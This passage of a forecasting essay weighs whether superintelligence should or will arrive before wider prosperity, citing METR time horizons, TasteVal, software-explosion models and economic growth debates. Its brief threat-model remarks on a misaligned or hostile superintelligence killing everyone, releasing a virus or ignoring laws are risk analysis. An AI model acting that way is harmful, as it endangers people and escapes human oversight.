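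The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual economic growth in the developing world. If incomes kept pace, someone living on $3 a day would pass $8.30 a day in less than six years. At 2 percent growth, that would take about 51 years.

Amodei thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. His forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, so it is too soon to check whether he was right. AI has improved quickly since he wrote, but the World Bank's extreme poverty rate has not changed since 2019, so the poorest people have not yet seen the kind of growth he hoped for.

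His forecast also does not establish that superintelligence should come first. The AI he describes is not far above the best human experts, which is roughly where Plan A would pause. If AI at that level can cure most diseases and make poor countries rich, people could have much of the benefit while waiting to build anything more powerful.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains how AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. Discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, and adding researchers brings diminishing returns. The paper therefore estimates that progress at ten times the normal speed would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Human research effort grows by only about 4 percent a year.

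The research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run the systems on, and the systems need about a tenth as much for the same work. Once AI does as much research as people do, even fivefold growth a year would multiply its effort by about ten million in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the increase in research effort required for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold, and still think such progress is more likely than not. Their cautious estimate doesn't depend on a feedback loop in AI research.

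Robots could then build factories, power stations and more robots. Industrial output might double every few years, or even every few months. Collecting the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would give people 100 times as much energy as they use now, and far more solar energy is available in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of new technology to more than double average incomes even without these robots. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year, which is fast but well below Amodei's 20 percent.

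The same decade would bring dangers that people would have much less time to deal with. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

In the real decade, people might face engineered diseases and swarms of insect-sized drones. One large aircraft hangar could hold enough of these drones to kill everyone on Earth. A dictator with an automated army would no longer need human soldiers to be loyal. Countries might race to claim resources in space, and whoever settled a star system first might keep it forever. People would also have to decide whether AI systems deserve rights, without knowing whether they are conscious.

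Such speed weakens Bostrom's argument. A technology that would have come ten years after superintelligence might now come one year after it. That may give a superintelligence plenty of time to prepare, but leave governments too little time to decide whether to follow its advice. Less capable AI might also help someone make a biological weapon or seize power before superintelligence arrives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave nanotechnology to an aligned superintelligence, since they expect it late in the intelligence explosion. They don't think cooperation can wait, because whoever wins the race to superintelligence will then have much less reason to share power. While nobody knows who will win, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power to a 20 percent chance of all of it.

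### If alignment fails or only a few people benefit

A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone before nanotechnology exists. Bostrom replied in 2003 that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity has to take the risk at some point. The danger then counts against building it first only to the extent that waiting would reduce it. This is a fair point, but it won't persuade people who want a treaty, because they expect the extra years of alignment research to reduce the danger a great deal.

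Another answer is that researchers will learn to control advanced AI only by working on it, so delaying AI also delays the solution. This is a reason to keep improving AI in small steps, but not to build a superintelligence before researchers know how to control it.

Bostrom warned that even an aligned superintelligence might serve only the people who built it. He argued that everyone should get a significant share of the benefits, which he thought could be so vast that even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if machines replace most workers, the owners of land and machines will receive most of the income unless governments redistribute it.

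Richer countries could already pay everyone in extreme poverty an extra dollar a day for less than half a percent of world output, but they have not. In a world 100 times richer, the same help would cost less than 0.005 percent, so countries might agree to it more easily. But people whose work nobody needs would have less power to demand it.

### If superintelligence comes late

The futurist Jamais Cascio objected in 2007 that superintelligence may come too late to solve the problems that people neglect while they wait for it. In *No time for the singularity*, the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder makes a similar point about climate change, which he thinks sets a hard deadline for transforming the world, whether or not people are ready. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that people might build superintelligence within a century, but he thinks this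 is less likely than enthusiasts do. He adds that people would still need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change in the meantime.

Someone who wants superintelligence first can agree with all three. Wanting it to arrive before nanotechnology is no reason to stop cutting emissions or handing out medicine. A very long wait also looks less likely than it did in 2007, given how fast AI is improving. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to put off some work that AI will soon do much better, such as searching for new drugs by hand. Putting it off could do serious harm if AI takes longer than expected.

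Suppose a vaccine programme would save 100,000 lives a year, starting five years from now. If superintelligence makes the programme unnecessary in ten years, the programme will have saved 500,000 people; if that takes 30 years, 2.5 million. It is worth running either way. A programme that takes 15 years to set up would save nobody in the first case and 1.5 million in the second. Cancelling this slower programme would be reasonable only for someone very confident that superintelligence will come early, be aligned, and reach the people who need the vaccine.

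## The view that the timing does not depend on social conditions

On one view, building superintelligence requires only chips, electricity, money and talented researchers, and a few rich places can supply all four. Its arrival date would then depend little on whether the rest of the world is rich or peaceful, or whether people have settled Mars.

People who hold the strongest form of this view accept that social conditions may determine whether superintelligence goes well. They deny only that space settlement, higher living standards or cooperation has to come first. The rate of extreme poverty has not fallen since 2019, yet in that time AI has gone from writing passable paragraphs to doing a good part of the research that improves AI.

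AI development still depends on a few places continuing to operate. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A war over Taiwan could therefore delay AI by years, while a civil war in a country that makes no chips would hardly affect it.

### Vinge on competition

Vinge expected competition to keep the work going despite governments' fears, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbade such an advance would ensure that somebody else got it first. He thought competition would also defeat attempts to build strict rules into the machines, because a machine with fewer rules would be more capable.

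The obstacles Vinge took seriously were technical. If a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed, as some researchers suspected, the computers of the early 1990s might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware might then stop improving before it was good enough, because people couldn't automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Vinge was still cautious twelve years later, when *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) described the singularity as "not at all a sure thing", though the most likely future if there was no catastrophe.

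Vinge's argument explains why each competitor keeps working on superintelligence while the others do. It is weaker if only two or three competitors can build the machine, since they might all stop together, and weaker still if they come to believe that nobody could control it. Rivalry is also a social condition. If Vinge is right, a competitive world would get superintelligence sooner than a cooperative one, so the date does depend on cooperation, but cooperation would delay superintelligence, which is the opposite of what the causal requirement implies.

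### Kurzweil's curve

Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traced that trend back to the beginning of the twentieth century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. By his figures, the number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Two world wars and the Great Depression did not visibly alter the curve. In 2005 he predicted a singularity in 2045.

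The economist William Nordhaus checked the history in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), using estimates of how much work the machines could do. He confirmed that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, but he also found that progress became sharply faster around the Second World War. The war probably contributed to this, because the British built Colossus to break German codes and the US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of shells.

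Fairly long interruptions would also be hard to see on Kurzweil's chart. If computing power normally doubled every three years but stood still for five, it would be at about a third of its expected level. That is a dip of half an order of magnitude on a chart that covers about fifteen. Kurzweil also chose which machines to plot, and record-setting machines are easier to remember than disappointing ones.

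The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised two more objections in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). The first is that a trend can end at any time, because it is not a law of physics. The second is that fast computers are not enough, because human-level software would require a deep understanding of the mind, which gets harder to extend the more scientists learn. The first objection is still sound, but the second looks weaker now because companies have built very capable AI without anything like a complete theory of the mind.

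Kurzweil's argument supports only the narrower claim that computing can improve through terrible events as long as at least one rich country keeps paying for it. American factories came through both world wars almost untouched. His data don't show what would happen if every rich country collapsed at once.

### When software research speeds itself up

AI progress comes from better chips and from algorithms that do more with the same chips. If AI takes over the research on algorithms, each improvement adds to the effort that produces the next one. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that this loop could keep accelerating progress even if nobody made any more chips. The last stretch before superintelligence would then require little more than existing data centres.

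It depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. One doubling of software then requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But twice as efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the work also gets done twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

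2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, this is less than 1 and progress speeds up. If r is less than 1, progress slows down, although AI is doing all the research.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.3 months | 6.8 months | 7.7 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
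| 0.9 | 13.0 months | 24 months | 14.5 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. After the first two doublings, the top and bottom rows are less than two months apart, so it would be hard to tell from early progress alone which side of the threshold we were on.

With r at 1.1, the formula implies infinitely efficient software after about 16 years, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to the limits of software. It also includes the initial boost from automation and the diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel.

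Eth and Davidson think the record of past research suggests that r could be high enough. The record is hard to interpret because AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time. Some of the progress that seems to come from more research may be due to having more chips for experiments, and a software-only loop would not add chips.

They also consider two bottlenecks. Training a new AI from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. If r were 2, the doublings would shrink from a year to three months by the fifth one. If every doubling also required a three-month training run, progress could not get any faster after that. According to a forum summary of the same title, better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could get shorter as the loop continues. That is plausible, but it requires each round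 of improvements to keep reducing the time and computing power needed for the next round of experiments.

### What METR measures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks, mostly in software, that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. The AI itself may be much quicker.

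To calculate it, METR times people on a set of tasks and has each AI attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects the AI's ability and β measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50 percent. If α is 6 and β is 1, for example, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the AI would succeed on about 75 percent of half-hour tasks and 29 percent of two-hour ones.

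By this measure, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. In November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Progress has also sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days since 2023.

The long tasks are hard to measure. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors as large as the normal differences between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation tested. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. However, METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder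 tasks, which could still distort the trend.

Doublings of the time horizon also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend.

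The more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble the work that leads to superintelligence. A computer can check most of them automatically, and companies can train AI very effectively on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics and warns that it may not extend to other areas. METR has now added tasks that take more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the best models a year ago were clearly below it.

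Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with internal figures from two AI companies, using a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. Naam estimates that the chart implies time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google found. These ratios depend on his method of converting scores from another index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

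If Naam is right that the gap is 33-fold, and it stays the same, AI will reach any given horizon on real work five doublings, or about 18 months, later than on METR's tasks. That delay would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to wait for a town on Mars. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay could become very long, but four months of data is weak evidence of a trend.

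### TasteVal and the feedback loop

An AI that codes very well could still waste most of a company's computing power on pointless experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments and learns from them in *TasteVal*. They gave eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data, to 20 AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The model or expert decided what to try and what to conclude, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

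The result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert on a problem needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had an overall multiplier of 0.03, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. The figures are imprecise because there were only eight problems, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

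The models' final scores improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. AI has therefore become much faster at reaching a good result, but its best results are improving far more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that are easy to score. When they hid the scoring method for four of these problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance.

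They did not test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. They did look for original ideas, and found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified. The experts' submissions contained none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent something, so the test does not settle whether AI can.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to see what it would mean for the feedback loop. The chance that better research judgement alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, because it assumes that the trend continues and that the skills they did not measure improve just as fast.

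They also used a model by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated that AI's contribution to research was growing at a little under 60 percent of the rate needed for a self-sustaining loop. When they added better choice of experiments to the model, the loop became self-sustaining for most of the values Cunningham's team thought plausible. But this requires AI to direct every experiment and no research money to go to people. If people still received a third of the budget, the loop would fail whenever experiments took more than about 30 percent of it. Even a loop inside a single company therefore depends on how much work its managers are willing to hand over to AI.

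Nobody outside the companies can see how much AI is speeding up AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A doubling would be large, but a self-sustaining loop requires the speedup to keep growing as the AI improves.

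### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who worry that a treaty would concentrate power, expect a much slower transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods, and both from the time people take to adopt the products and reorganise their work. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines and changed how they trained their workers.

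Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes can kill people. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system on its own patients, decide who is responsible for errors and persuade doctors to use it. A more capable model shortens some of these steps, but the hospital still has to complete them.

Slow adoption is compatible with the view that timing is independent of social conditions, because that view concerns when superintelligence will exist, and electric motors existed long before factories made good use of them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think that capability itself depends on real-world use. Self-driving cars took many years to go from impressive demonstrations to carrying passengers without a driver, because developers had to find rare dangers on real roads and could expand only as fast as safety allowed. If AI has to learn good judgement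 in the same way, by working in hospitals, courts and companies, then those institutions' willingness to use it would affect the date of superintelligence.

AI research may be an exception. An AI company can give its own researchers a new system the day it is ready, without approval from a regulator or hospital board, and can find out fairly quickly whether an algorithm works. The TasteVal results suggest that a lot of research judgement can improve this way. METR's results for open-ended tasks give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, although models are getting better at those tasks too.

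In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They still think how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability, and they see a widening gap between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Their position is closer to that of the supporters of a feedback loop than the title "normal technology" suggests.

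The two timetables could differ by many years. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence in 2031, and the system designs a new cancer drug within a week. The trials last until 2037, and a poor country with few clinics doesn't get the drug until 2045. Someone who judged AI by cancer deaths would think very little had happened in the early 2030s, even though the company was replacing each system with a new one within weeks.

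The singularity could therefore come in two stages. Superintelligent machines could arrive as soon as a few laboratories managed to build them, but much of the technological change would still have to wait for factories, trials and laws. Slow adoption would give workers and governments more time to adjust, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence, which could release a virus without anyone's approval. A lack of AI in clinics in 2030 also wouldn't be good evidence that superintelligence was far away.

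## Does AI progress need a much richer world economy?

Even if hospitals are slow to adopt AI, the world economy might start growing much faster before superintelligence arrives. Paul Christiano predicted in 2018 that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for historical precedents, quotes his related forecast that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Eliezer Yudkowsky instead thinks the economy will probably grow at about its usual rate until a superintelligence kills everyone.

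If Christiano is right, something like the predictive requirement holds, because the world will become about twice as rich before the fastest change begins. But AI would produce most of that wealth, so nobody would have to make the world rich first. The causal requirement is the stronger claim that AI progress will stall unless the economy becomes much larger or people in poor countries become much better off.

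### The four-year test

Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. At the recent rate of roughly 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1900 took 40, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took 15. Growth has been slower since then, so a four-year doubling would be nearly four times as fast as any on record.

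Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable, and people will use it widely because it makes money. He gave his forecast about a 30 percent chance of being wrong.

Yudkowsky has two main objections. The first is that a small improvement in a mind can greatly increase what it can do. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees can't build even inefficient power stations. The second is that laws and bureaucracy hold back much of the economy. Trials and approval already take far longer than designing a vaccine, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save little time. An AI that could build houses cheaply would still need planning permission. Economic output might therefore hardly rise until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

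In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip factories to expand so fast that they bid up the price of everything they use. He expected investment, and probably revenue, to reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky could imagine excellent coding tools, self-driving cars and a large industry of AI companions, but he did not expect AI to earn trillions. He agreed that a year of 10 percent economic growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

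Investment in 2026 looks more like what Christiano described. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on data centres and other capital this year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026), although only part of that will go towards automating AI research. World output has not sped up in the same way, which fits Yudkowsky's forecast but also Christiano's, because his "slow" takeoff would be slow only compared with Yudkowsky's.

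*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why. If AI can do anything people do, total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. Suppose that people's output stays constant while AI's output multiplies every year. Total output would then grow like this in the years up to its first one-year doubling:

| AI's output each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
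|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Grows tenfold | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 100% |

In the top row, output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth would take it past double, so Christiano's forecast would come true. In the bottom row, output grows by only about 12 percent before it doubles in a year, so his forecast would be wrong. The first year looks normal in both rows, so growth of 3 percent in 2026 is very weak evidence about whether the economy will be doubling every year in the early 2030s.

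### Ideas get harder to find

The economic case for the causal requirement starts with the supply of researchers. In the growth models of the economist Chad Jones, new ideas come from people looking for them, and each idea is harder to find than the last. A simple version is

g = k × R ÷ A^β

where g is the yearly growth rate of technology, A is its level, R is the number of researchers and k is a constant. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and several colleagues found that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same rate. Their estimates imply a β of about 3 for the economy as a whole.

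With β at 3, doubling technology makes research eight times as hard (2³), so the world needs eight times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate. If the number of researchers rises by 4 percent a year, it takes 53 years to grow eightfold. If it rises by 1 percent a year, it takes about 209 years, which is also how long technology takes to double in the long run.

Rich countries would struggle to supply 4 percent more researchers every year, because their populations are barely growing and many of their talented young people already go to university. Poor countries have far more people who could have become scientists but never had the schooling. Raising living standards there would bring some of them into research, and in this model technological progress would eventually slow without them. This is a good argument that prosperity advances technology, but the effect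 is slow. A child who starts school today will not be a researcher until the late 2040s. In the meantime, AI companies can also recruit from other fields, since only a small share of the world's scientists work on AI.

The argument changes once AI systems also do research, because R then includes them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, once AI does as much research as people do, doubling the number of human researchers would add less research effort than AI adds in four months. Hardware to run these systems would also be plentiful. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 million to 171 million agents based on the most advanced AI models. If one in a hundred did research, at least 330,000 agents would be working on it day and night, although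 many might be much less useful than a scientist.

AI researchers need chips rather than schooling. Suppose that doubling the level of technology lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research has also become eight times as hard, so progress slows to a quarter of its earlier speed unless the number of chips quadruples. For AI software alone, the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow much more slowly, which is why a feedback loop on existing chips is possible. The world would no longer depend on poor countries for researchers, but it might depend on a bigger economy to pay for the chips.

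Jones doubts that AI will make growth explode soon. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links", tasks that are essential and hard to improve, will hold growth back. If a project has ten steps that take an hour each and AI makes nine of them instant, the project takes one hour instead of ten, and making AI even better at those nine steps would save no more time. In a preliminary analysis of American data, they find that past automation helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. That suggests growth could be fast once machines can do the remaining step, but disappointing until then.

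### The broad-automation argument

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil think AI progress can't speed up dramatically until much of the ordinary economy is automated. They worked at the research group Epoch AI before moving to Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They therefore have a commercial interest in this view, though their argument doesn't depend on it.

The argument that AI progress needs a much richer world economy begins with the cost of computing. Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that the computing power used to train the largest AI models had grown tenfold nine or ten times over about a decade. A major new ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, had arrived about once every three tenfold increases. He thought three or four more increases might be possible before data centres, power stations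 and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. After that, computing could keep growing quickly only if the economy did. Three or four increases would be enough for roughly one more major ability, but he suspected that AI needed several, including the ability to pursue a goal coherently over a long time.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development has accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 percent yearly growth in American output per hour since 1988. Investment in more equipment and buildings accounted for about half of that growth. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on researchers' labour. They conclude that AI will add most to the economy by doing ordinary jobs, and that the proceeds will pay for more chips.

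The remaining step is to show that AI research can't take a short cut by automating itself. Erdil and Barnett think it can't, because researchers have to test their ideas and the tests need chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers and chips each account for half the cost of AI research, and s is below 1, then even an unlimited number of AI researchers sharing the same chips could multiply the output of research by at most

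2^(s ÷ (1 − s))

An estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing puts s at 0.7, which gives a limit of about five. The limit is two if s is 0.5 and about 500 if s is 0.9, and there is no limit if s is 1 or above. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of s for AI research, so this crucial step relies on the manufacturing estimate.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated about a 10 percent chance that AI software progress would speed up tenfold over the next decade without much growth in computing power. He expected AI to be able to do all the work that people can do remotely in about 20 years, and estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for such work. He also calculated that spending $10 trillion a year on data centres in 20 years' time would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.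 That spending is close to a tenth of today's world output, and would be much easier to afford in a larger economy.

*GATE* (2025), a mathematical model from Epoch AI, describes a feedback loop between AI and economic output. Society invests part of its output in chips and in research on hardware and software. This increases "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. AI can then do more kinds of work and more of each kind, so output rises, and society invests part of the gain in more AI. The model includes the extra cost of building factories quickly. Training an AI once and running many copies can increase the returns. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a company with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies and also train a better model. If each copy then does 20 percent more work, their total output is 2.4 times as large.

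GATE shows that the loop is possible, but it is a poor test of whether higher living standards have to come first. It leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, so it can't show whether a world that got richer in other ways would build better AI sooner. It also assumes that a single planner decides how much to invest for everyone and that data is no obstacle. The loop starts from the economy as it is, and AI produces the growth that pays for more AI. Even if the model is right, it gives no reason why poor countries would need to develop first.

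### Could AI research come first anyway?

AI companies may automate their own research before they automate the work that earns the most money overall. They know their research better than they know the work of estate agents, and speeding it up helps them stay ahead of competitors. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett on the EA Forum, contrasts their view with the more common one, in which an intelligence explosion comes first and an industrial explosion follows.

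Another post, *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, predicts that companies will concentrate their best people on the abilities that speed up AI research. For a year or two, models might then be worse at unrelated work than they could be, and teachers and novelists would experience automation later and more suddenly than researchers. This is plausible, but customers help pay for the chips, and a company that neglected its customers for two years might not be able to afford its research.

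Erdil and Barnett support their view with a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Only six seem to need abstract reasoning alone, while the others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. The list is good evidence about medicine but weak evidence about AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a better point about computer work. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and an AI that could also plan, test, coordinate with colleagues and understand vague requests could do most other office jobs too. They therefore thought AI would probably take over a large share of white-collar work before it fully replaced software engineers.

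Since then, AI has become better than human experts at choosing some AI experiments while doing only a small part of the world's office work. This looks more like the common story. But choosing experiments is only part of AI research. In an October 2026 article on whether AI can automate AI research, Epoch AI answered "Not yet".

The leading AI companies also don't have to wait for the world to produce more chips, because other organisations still own most of the existing ones. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Within a few years they may have a much larger share, and their growth will then depend more directly on total production. AI companies and their suppliers are already investing close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production then would take dramatic changes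 in the economy.

Today's AI budget of a trillion dollars is a little under 1 percent of world output. If people would never invest more than a tenth of world output in AI, the budget can grow about tenfold without the world getting any richer. A hundredfold increase would need a world economy about ten times as large, which would take 78 years at 3 percent growth or 13 years at 19 percent. The claim that superintelligence requires a much richer world is therefore false if superintelligence costs ten times today's budget, and much more plausible if it costs a hundred times as much. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling about 13-fold a year, which makes the tenfold figure easier to believe.

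### Money and jobs in late 2026

So far investors have been willing to fund AI computing before it is profitable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors then agreed to lend $34.5 billion for the computers. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors charged 8.5 percent interest on the other $4.5 billion, which had no such protection, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Developers borrowed about $15 billion more for five data centres, with Google providing some of the guarantees.

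The money came from banks, insurers and investment funds that manage the savings of mostly well-off people. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February.

Neither side's view fits these figures well. Erdil expected the industry's revenue growth to slow, but Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in about five months. Yet the two companies together earn less than half a percent of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimated for remote work. Besiroglu said $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much work AI does, because competition can keep prices far below what the work is worth to customers.

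Borrowing on this scale carries risks. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI this year, over twice as much as last year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that those companies' debts and commitments, including leases and guarantees, total just over $4 trillion. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Anthropic deal helps explain "circular", since Broadcom and Google guarantee payments for equipment they profit from. If AI revenue disappointed investors, customers and guarantors could get into financial trouble at the same time.

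A financial crash could delay superintelligence, perhaps by several years, by making it harder for AI companies to borrow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why current trends might break before the end of the decade, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. AI companies therefore depend on the rich world's financial system continuing to work, which is a much weaker condition than the world becoming far richer.

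The AI investment boom is already adding to world growth, but most of that growth comes from building data centres and chips, which is not evidence that AI has made other workers more productive. In 2025 Erdil estimated that the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each advanced chip, roughly what the average person in the world produces. Revenue per chip had not risen since 2023, even though models had become much more capable.

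The job market doesn't yet show the large waves of displacement that Erdil and Barnett expect before AI transforms science. Software engineering has adopted AI exceptionally fast, and an essay about the field in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, rejects the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it becomes capable enough. AI speeds up writing the code, but people still decide what to build and take responsibility for delivering it. If most office work is like this, broad automation will take a long time. Someone who believes broad automation has to come before superintelligence should then expect superintelligence later, while someone who thinks automating AI research is enough has little reason to change their forecast.

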